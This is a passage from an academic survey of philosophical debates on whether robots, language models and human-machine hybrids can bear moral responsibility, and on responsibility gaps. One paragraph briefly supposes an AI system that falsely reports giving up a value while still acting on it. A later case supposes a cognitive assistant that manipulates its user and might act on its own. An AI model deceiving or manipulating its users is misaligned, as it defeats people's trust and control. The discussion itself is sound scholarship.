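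But somebody has to set up the evolution and decide which robots survive. Gudmunsen regards dogs as a borderline case of design because people bred them selectively, and developers who select robots for usefulness would be doing much the same. His proposal therefore seems to require evolution with very little human selection, which few developers would have reason to pay for. Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, has since argued that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility, though they would be much harder to build under some theories than under others.

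Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, reaches a conclusion about machines close to Hakli and Mäkelä's, but draws on Robert Kane's work rather than Mele's. He distinguishes limiting what people can do from controlling what they want. If someone secretly leaves you only two options, both of which harm a neighbour, you may still be responsible for the one you freely choose, but you are not responsible if that person planted the wish to harm the neighbour in your mind. Courtenage thinks a machine's design determines its wishes as well as its options.

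Courtenage and Mäkelä both note that a company acts through people who make their own choices, but they draw opposite conclusions. Mäkelä takes this as a reason to deny that the company is responsible, while Courtenage thinks it makes the company free enough to be responsible. Courtenage also allows that a machine might be responsible if its design were "weak", meaning so general and abstract that it left the machine enough freedom.

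### A robot that could revise its values

Much therefore depends on whether a robot could shed the values its makers gave it. Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that it could, because a robot with no pro-attitude at the start would do nothing. This shows that a robot needs a motive to begin with, but not that it must keep that motive. A child may start practising the piano for sweets, come to love music, and lose interest in the sweets. Suppose the garden robot could arrange its own retraining and, after learning about the shed, decided to care less about clearing leaves. On Mele's definition, that value would have been sheddable and therefore not compelled.

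They could reply that the robot must judge its old values by some standard, and that engineers supplied that standard too. This matters in Beth's case, where reflection supports her new values only because the brainwashers made sure it would. But if an agent had to choose every standard it reasons with, no human would be autonomous either. Mele's definition does not require this, because it applies to one pro-attitude at a time. A robot could meet it if it could shed any one of its values in light of the others, even if it could never shed them all at once.

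The 2016 argument would not apply to a system like this. Hakli and Mäkelä could object that engineers had built its ability to revise its values, but they would then again be claiming that engineering alone undermines autonomy, which Mele's theory does not support. And if the ability to shed values is what robots lack, engineers can promise to build it, as they have promised the other capacities.

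It would be harder to tell whether a system had really revised its values. A system could report that it had given up a value and still act on it. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* argues that identifying mental states inside AI systems is prohibitively difficult and will probably remain so.

### Gogoshin's rule-abiding robots

Dane Leigh Gogoshin, a member of Hakli and Mäkelä's research group, thinks that responsibility requires much less than autonomy. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, starts from the British philosopher P. F. Strawson's idea that responsible agents are those to whom our practices of praise and blame are suited. She asks what we respond to when we praise and blame. If a man breaks a promise to help a friend move house because he wants to see the end of a match, the friend's resentment stings and gives him a motive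 to keep his next promise, but it is not what made breaking this one wrong. Gogoshin concludes that praise and blame mainly train behaviour, and writes that in this respect "we are programming one another", since we cannot see other people's motives and rarely ask why someone did the right thing.

Mäkelä holds that an agent is morally responsible if it can reliably behave as moral norms require. Robots that could do this would be responsible and would belong to the moral community. Mäkelä leaves it to others to determine whether engineers can build such robots.

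Gogoshin mentions Hakli and Mäkelä only in passing, but part of her argument is relevant to theirs. She agrees that such robots would not be morally autonomous but denies that responsibility requires moral autonomy. She argues that programming does not rule out responsibility if the agent can still change course, as people can despite their conditioning. She also cites Susan Wolf's point that someone whose character makes her incapable of cruelty still deserves praise for her kindness.

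Gogoshin concedes that robots cannot feel guilt or be hurt by blame, and that blaming them could turn them into scapegoats. She proposes institutions that would make amends on their behalf, and thinks we should have the same for people who cannot fully answer for what they do. A more serious problem is her claim that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity to follow them. This implies that the worst offenders, whom we blame most readily, are not responsible. A theory based on our actual practices should not have this result. The fairness test that Mäkelä applied to groups avoids it, because it can be fair to blame someone who could have followed the norms but never did.

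Gogoshin also describes two other arguments that machines can be responsible. In one, Christian List argues that an AI system could be responsible in the way he thinks a company can, if it can make moral judgements and act on them, get the information it needs, and control its choices. Hakli and Mäkelä would reply that a robot could meet all three conditions and still not be responsible, because of its history.

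Daniel Tigard separates several kinds of responsibility and suggests that a machine might have one without the others. One kind is attributability, the sense in which Tuomela and Mäkelä called groups responsible in 2016. Mäkelä could still deny that robots have it by arguing that a group's members choose its values together, while a robot's values are chosen by its makers. But this would again conflict with his 2007 argument.

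### Language models

Recent writers on language models have mostly argued from the capacities these systems have or lack. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) divides the debate between those who think a sufficiently complex system could have the capacities for moral agency and sceptics who say present systems lack consciousness, moral understanding, intentionality or the ability to act for reasons. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) accepts that we can judge a model's outputs by moral standards, but assigns responsibility to the people and institutions that design, deploy and use it.

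In her Oxford doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that AI systems could in principle be moral agents without being conscious. In her view, existing language models are not moral agents, because they lack mental states and so cannot act intentionally, and because they have only minimal moral competence. She asks whether it would matter if an apparent moral agent had come from a laboratory, but her case against present systems rests on what they lack. Developers can respond to such a case by promising a better model, so the question is whether the history argument is harder to answer.

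The argument needs some adjustment for language models. Developers first train a model to predict text and then train it further, often with rewards, to behave as they want. The finished model usually runs without a reward function, so it is hard to maintain that the reward function is one of the model's pro-attitudes. But the model did not choose the dispositions that training gave it, and it cannot retrain itself while answering a user's questions. If those dispositions are pro-attitudes at all, they look compelled.

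Early training resembles the devil's act of creation, because the model does not yet have any control over its values that developers could override. Later training may be closer to what the dean did to Beth. By then the model can discuss and criticise values, and if this amounts to real reflection, developers bypass it when they train different values into the model. The comparison with Beth is therefore more apt the more capable of reflection we think the model was before its final training.

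## Whether people and machines can share responsibility

If machines cannot be to blame for what they do, then either people are to blame or nobody is. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that nobody may be to blame for what learning machines do, and he called this the responsibility gap. One of his examples, as Champagne recounts in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), is a lift system that learns to keep waiting times short. Its manufacturer may be able to prove that it will perform well in the long run, but cannot predict what it will do on a particular occasion.

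Suppose a hospital installs such a system. It learns that hardly anyone calls a lift from the top floor at night, so it starts keeping all the cars on the ground floor. One night a patient on the top floor needs urgent surgery, the lift takes two minutes longer to arrive than it used to, and the patient dies. The engineers had tested the system, but the tests had not revealed this problem.

According to *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on most accounts people are responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it, could have known what their actions might lead to, and acted freely. The engineers and the hospital's managers acted freely, but it seems none of them could have foreseen the delay or controlled the lift that night.

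This differs from the older "problem of many hands". In the 1980s a radiation machine called Therac-25 massively overdosed six patients, contributing to the deaths of three. Several people had made mistakes, and it is hard to single out one culprit because software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and inadequate investigation of earlier accidents all played a part. In the lift case nobody seems to have done anything wrong, so considering the people as a group does not help. Hakli and Mäkelä argue in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* that no collection of people has the necessary knowledge and control either.

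Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility we can attribute to any person or collection of people and how much someone should bear according to robust intuitions. Pettit similarly thinks some blame is left over when we blame only a company's members, but he can assign it to the company.

### Hanson's and Neuhäuser's proposals

One remedy is to assign part of the blame to the machine. F. Allan Hanson, an American anthropologist, proposes something close to this in *Beyond the Skin Bag* (2009). He starts with the example of Eurotransplant, a computerised system that ranks patients waiting for organs by compatibility, age, waiting time and other factors. He asks whether responsibility for its rankings lies only with the programmers and users or also with the databases, hardware and software.

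His answer depends on who performs an action. When a student looks up a book in an online catalogue, most of us would say that the student did it. Hanson says that the student, the catalogue and the computers did it together, because the student could not have done it without them. He calls such a combination an extended agency.

Hanson applies the idea to a murder in which one man lures the victim into the street and another runs him down with a car. He accepts that responsibility requires awareness and free choice, which only the two men had. But he holds that it also requires that somebody did the deed, and this deed took a car. He therefore holds the men and the car responsible as a whole, without claiming that the car is responsible by itself. He calls this "joint responsibility", a phrase that Mäkelä and Miller use only for people who act together.

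Hanson's earlier version, *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency*, treated moral responsibility as a kind of causal responsibility. The philosopher Ronald Giere objected in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough* that an object does not become morally responsible just because the outcome could not have happened without it. The objection still applies to the later version, since the murder also needed a road and air for the driver to breathe. Hanson leaves out things that make little difference or are always present. That is a sensible way to describe an event, but it gives no moral reason to include the car and exclude the air.

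He has a better argument about systems that learn. If Eurotransplant used machine learning, he says, we would eventually be unable to work out what the people and the computers had each contributed, and could only hold the whole responsible. We already treat individuals this way, blaming someone without trying to separate the effects of their genes, upbringing and passing impulses. But an individual can understand the blame and answer it as one person, while a combination of doctors and computers can do so only through the doctors.

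In 2015, the German philosopher Christian Neuhäuser proposed instead that responsible groups could include present-day robots, though he does not think the robots are responsible agents themselves. As Hakli and Mäkelä describe his view, people and machines can form a hybrid agent, a collective that as a whole meets the conditions of moral agency. The machine, as a relatively autonomous part, then carries some responsibility for its share of what the hybrid does. In the hospital, the hybrid might consist of the lift system, the technicians and the night staff.

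The idea still has defenders. In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, Kropp and Renner (2026) argue that when therapy relies on automated systems, we cannot attribute responsibility to separate actors, human or digital, because it arises from the relations between them.

### Three arguments that Hakli and Mäkelä call invalid

Hakli and Mäkelä replied to such proposals in *Bad Arguments for Responsibility Sharing* (2018), a paper for the Robophilosophy conference in Vienna. They identify three forms of argument for shared responsibility, based on gradual properties, responsibility gaps and extended agency. They aim to show that all three are invalid, meaning that the premises could be true and the conclusion false. The abstract lists the forms without spelling them out, so the account below reconstructs them from the positions Hakli and Mäkelä were answering.

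The argument from gradual properties would be that responsibility depends on things like autonomy and control, which come in degrees, so robots, which have some of both, have some responsibility. This does not follow, because there may be a threshold below which there is no responsibility. The right to vote, for example, depends on age, but a nine-year-old does not have a partial right to vote. A defender could make the argument valid by adding the premise that responsibility has no threshold, and could point out that we hold teenagers partly responsible. But this premise is doubtful, since we do not hold a baby even slightly responsible for what it breaks.

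Some people argue from responsibility gaps: when no human being is fully to blame for a harm, they conclude that the machine must bear the rest of the blame. This follows only if somebody is always to blame for a harm, which is false. If an earthquake that nobody could have predicted brings down a well-built bridge, the engineers are innocent, but that does not make the bridge blameworthy. Even if somebody had to be to blame, we would still need a reason to think that the machine could be.

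The argument from extended agency is that a person and a machine performed an action together, that whoever performs an action is responsible for it, and that the machine is therefore partly responsible. The mistake is to assume that what is true of a whole is also true of its parts. A jury can convict a defendant, for example, but a single juror cannot. Hanson does not make this mistake, because he assigns responsibility to the whole and denies that the car has any of its own. Hakli and Mäkelä cite him in 2019 as someone who thinks robots could be partly responsible, which goes further than he did. Giere has a better objection to Hanson, which is that something can be needed for an action without being part of what is responsible for it.

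Hakli and Mäkelä need an argument of their own to show that the conclusion of the three invalid arguments is false, because an invalid argument can still have a true conclusion.

### The case against hybrid agents

Their 2019 paper defends a conditional claim: if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partly responsible either. Together with their history argument against robot responsibility, it gives the following case:

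1. Only a moral agent is fit to bear moral responsibility.
2. To be partly responsible for something is to bear some moral responsibility for it.
3. So a robot that is not a moral agent cannot be even partly responsible.
4. Robots cannot be moral agents, because of how they come by their values.
5. So robots cannot be partly responsible.

The conditional claim in step 3 is much more secure than step 4. Someone who rejects the history argument but thinks present-day systems lack understanding can still conclude from the first three steps that the hospital lift bears no blame.

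Hakli and Mäkelä also reject the claim that the hybrid as a whole is to blame, which Neuhäuser could still make while accepting all this. Their reason probably comes from Mäkelä's work on groups. He argued in 2007 that even a group made up entirely of people is not autonomous enough to be responsible in its own right. Replacing some of the people with machines would not make it more autonomous. That leaves joint responsibility, which the members share among themselves. By step 5 the machines cannot take a share, so only the people can be responsible.

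If this is the argument, it has the same difficulties as the 2007 argument. It also fits poorly with the 2016 paper in which Tuomela and Mäkelä held BP responsible for the Gulf of Mexico oil disaster. If BP was to blame then, it is hard to see why it would escape blame merely by replacing some of its engineers with software.

In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox argues that a company with AI members would not necessarily escape responsibility. He thinks the company can understand moral matters through its human members, even if its AI members cannot. But it is culpable for a particular action only if it could apply that understanding to the action, so people must have the right roles in bringing the action about. A company that left its safety decisions entirely to software might not be culpable for them, however bad they were.

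Storrs-Fox also considers the reply that we could just blame the human members as a group, but answers that they may not form one. A company's left-handed employees have no separate aims as left-handers and do nothing together separately from the rest of the staff, and the same might be true of the human members of a company of humans and machines.

This is a good objection to blaming a second, all-human group agent. Mäkelä does not need such an agent, because joint responsibility requires only people who each do their part in something they are doing together. Two technicians who install the lift system are jointly responsible for installing it, regardless of what else is part of the hospital. Mäkelä's view has more trouble with employees coordinated only by the software, since they may not know what they are contributing to.

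### People who think with AI devices

Not every combination of a person and a machine is a group. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen et al. 2025), which Hakli and Mäkelä co-wrote, discusses AI-extenders, AI devices that perform part of their users' thinking. One example is a taxi driver who always follows a navigation app. She knows her way around the city very well with it but would be almost lost without it.

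Following José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold, they write A[E] for an agent A extended by a device E, and A+E for a collective in which the two collaborate. The taxi driver and her app are an A[E], because the app does not pursue anything by itself. A warehouse worker and a delivery robot that plans its own route would be closer to A+E. An A[E] includes only one agent, so that agent has nobody to share responsibility with, but the device may affect whether she is a moral agent at all.

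Telakivi and colleagues adapt three conditions of moral agency from the philosopher Kenneth Himma. A moral agent must:

1. be able to choose freely;
2. be able to weigh moral reasons in working out what to do;
3. have the motivation and the ability to act on the result.

For each condition, they present two thought experiments, one about a person whom a device helps to meet it and one about a person whom a device prevents from meeting it. The technology for many of the devices exists. By 2010, for example, researchers had designed a wristband that warns children with ADHD of a coming outburst and suggests ways to calm down. But most of the devices in the paper are not in use, and the paper provides no evidence about how well they would work.

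Riku cannot read other people's emotions, although he would like to take them into account. He often fails to notice that he has upset someone, so he cannot consider what to do about it. He starts wearing a smart helmet that detects emotions from faces, movements and tone of voice, and he learns to use this information in deciding how to act. Telakivi and colleagues conclude that he now meets the second condition in a new class of social situations and is responsible for how he behaves in them. For example, if he goes on teasing a colleague who is close to tears, he can no longer be excused on the grounds that he could not have known she was upset.

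It is not clear, however, that Riku was ever less of a moral agent. Philosophers distinguish an excuse, which covers a particular act, from an exemption, which means that a person is not fit to be blamed, either at all or in some area of life. Telakivi and colleagues say that the helmet removes an exemption. But even without it, Riku could weigh moral reasons once he knew about them, and he could have asked the colleague how she felt. He lacked information, and ignorance is normally an excuse. The helmet does make him responsible for more of what he does, but it may do so by giving him information, as glasses make a driver responsible for reading the road signs.

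Reko is a moral agent from the start. Busy with work, his children's hobbies and old friends, he tries a "cognitive assistant", an app connected to wearable devices. It plans his tasks, suggests replies to messages and sometimes advises him to drop a commitment. This goes well at first, but he later feels that he is no longer in charge. Telakivi and colleagues say that the device now manipulates him and that his choices come from it rather than from his own will. He no longer meets the first condition, and his moral agency is diminished.

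Suppose the assistant advises Reko to cancel a visit to a sick friend, and he does so without thinking. It would be odd to excuse him completely, because he installed the app and could probably have ignored it. Telakivi and colleagues say whether he is to blame depends on whether he chose to use the device and knew the risks. They also warn that it may be hard to stop using such devices, since they can be addictive and unused skills decline. Reko might therefore be to blame for letting himself become dependent on the app, even if he could not easily resist its advice by the time he cancelled the visit.

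### Where the person ends and the device begins

Telakivi and colleagues find that we judge the two cases differently, even though each consists of a person and a device that affects one of the three capacities. We readily say that Riku and his helmet, which seems to be part of the agent, together form a moral agent in a way that Riku alone did not. We regard Reko as a moral agent whom the app, which seems to be outside him, prevents from acting as one. We do not say that he and the app together form something less than a moral agent.

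They start from the capacities that make someone a moral agent and argue that whatever provides those capacities is part of the agent. The helmet provides one of them, while the app obstructs one. They add that a device can be part of someone's thinking without being part of the agent who is responsible for what that person does.

This explanation makes the boundary depend on how things turn out. By the same reasoning, Reko's assistant should have been part of him in the first weeks, when it was helping him keep his promises. It then moved outside him when it began to take over, although his devices and software had not changed. That is a strange way to draw the boundary of an agent, but it may be harmless for deciding whom to blame. Telakivi and colleagues also cite the philosophers Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, who hold that the main questions about responsibility and manipulation stay the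 same whichever side of the boundary we put the device on.

Telakivi and colleagues write that it was still an open question whether people extended by AI devices can be morally responsible. *Extended cognition, personal responsibility, and relational autonomy* (2010) had asked the more general question of whether extended entities can bear responsibility in addition to individuals or in place of them, and Hanson had already said yes. The 2025 paper by Telakivi and colleagues adds cases in which the device changes whether its user meets the conditions of responsibility.

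### Whether the 2025 paper fits the 2019 one

In 2019 Hakli and Mäkelä denied that a person and a robot can form a responsible hybrid. In 2025 they and their co-authors called the extended person a "hybrid, coupled system" and said that it can be a moral agent. The two claims are compatible because the earlier one concerns a person together with a machine (A+E), and the later one concerns a person extended by a machine (A[E]). When Riku is unkind, his helmet bears none of the blame, just as the part of his brain that recognises voices bears none.

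This brings Mäkelä closer to Hanson, since both now attribute responsibility to a whole that includes a device which is not responsible by itself. But Hanson includes anything that made an important contribution to the deed, such as a rope or a car, while the 2025 paper includes only what helps to make someone a moral agent, which is a much better reason for including something.

The compatibility depends on the device not being autonomous, which will be hard to judge. Telakivi and colleagues say that AI tools adapt to their users in unpredictable ways and may deprive the human being of the "final word". If Reko's assistant began to send messages and cancel visits by itself, he would go from being an extended person to being one half of a pair. By the 2019 argument, the assistant could not share the blame, and if Reko had no control over what it did, the responsibility gap would return.

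A more serious conflict is with Hakli and Mäkelä's earlier argument that a robot with every capacity of a moral agent would still not be responsible, because of how it had acquired those capacities. The three conditions in the 2025 paper mention only capacities, not how an agent acquired them. If it does not matter that engineers supplied part of Riku's ability to weigh moral reasons, we need to know why it matters in a robot.

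They could answer that the helmet gives Riku information and leaves his values alone, whereas engineers give a robot its values. This answer works less well for Lisa, another of the invented users, who is too depressed to act on her moral decisions. Her device gives her chemicals that strengthen her motivation, though it supports a value of her own, since she has already decided what she ought to do. If it also made her want things she had never valued, she would resemble the brainwashed Beth, and the three conditions would not distinguish this case from the original one. Adding a condition about history would make the two papers consistent.

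### Who answers for the harm

If neither the lift nor a hybrid can be to blame for the patient's death, perhaps nobody is. The philosopher Peter Königs accepts that such gaps may occur but thinks we need not worry much about them. According to Champagne, Königs holds that anyone whose carelessness or malice led to the harm is still to blame, however autonomous the machine was, so a gap can arise only where everyone took proper care. Königs also thinks the law can impose sanctions to prevent future harm, even where nobody deserves punishment for harm already done.

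Champagne replies that a harmless responsibility gap is a contradiction, like a calamity that bothers nobody. He argues that if it is good to be able to assign responsibility, it must be bad to be unable to. This does not follow. It is good that courts can convict the guilty, but they have not failed if a death turns out to have been an accident. If everyone at the hospital took proper care, it may be that nobody is to blame, in which case the intuition that someone must be is mistaken.

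Champagne also argues that it is hard to blame anyone for carelessness if the machine is truly autonomous, because its decisions are then causally detached from what its makers did. He compares such machines to the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys that might fly wherever they like, and asks whether we would give such guns to the police. The example supports Königs, because a police chief who handed out these guns would be to blame even if she could not predict where a bullet would go.

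Gogoshin, Mäkelä's colleague in Helsinki, is less worried still. In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (2024), she assumes that AI systems cannot be responsible and that gaps arise, but denies that they make our situation significantly new or worse. She thinks our practices of blame were already deeply flawed, and that AI does not threaten the real goods we associate with them. She also discusses John Danaher's warning that people may lose trust in the law if it cannot give them anyone to punish. She answers that we should resist the urge for retribution. That may be right, but people who do not resist it could still lose trust in the law.

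Besides punishment, victims may want an apology, an explanation or repair of the damage. *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency* says the harm lies in decisions that leave no recognisable human who can offer these. Königs's argument does not remove this worry, because the patient's family may need an explanation even if everyone took care. Kropp and Renner's view makes it worse, since a family cannot get an explanation from a set of relations.

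A hospital can deal with much of this in advance by deciding who will investigate any harm the lift causes, explain it and arrange compensation. Champagne likewise suggests requiring people to accept responsibility before they release an autonomous machine. Whoever accepts it needs the authority to change the system or switch it off, or she will only be a scapegoat.

On Hakli and Mäkelä's view, the machine cannot take any of the blame, so when we investigate the death we have to keep asking what people did. The engineers could not have known that the lift would leave the top floor without a car that night. But someone decided to let the lift learn in a hospital without always keeping one car free for emergencies, and may well have been careless in doing so.
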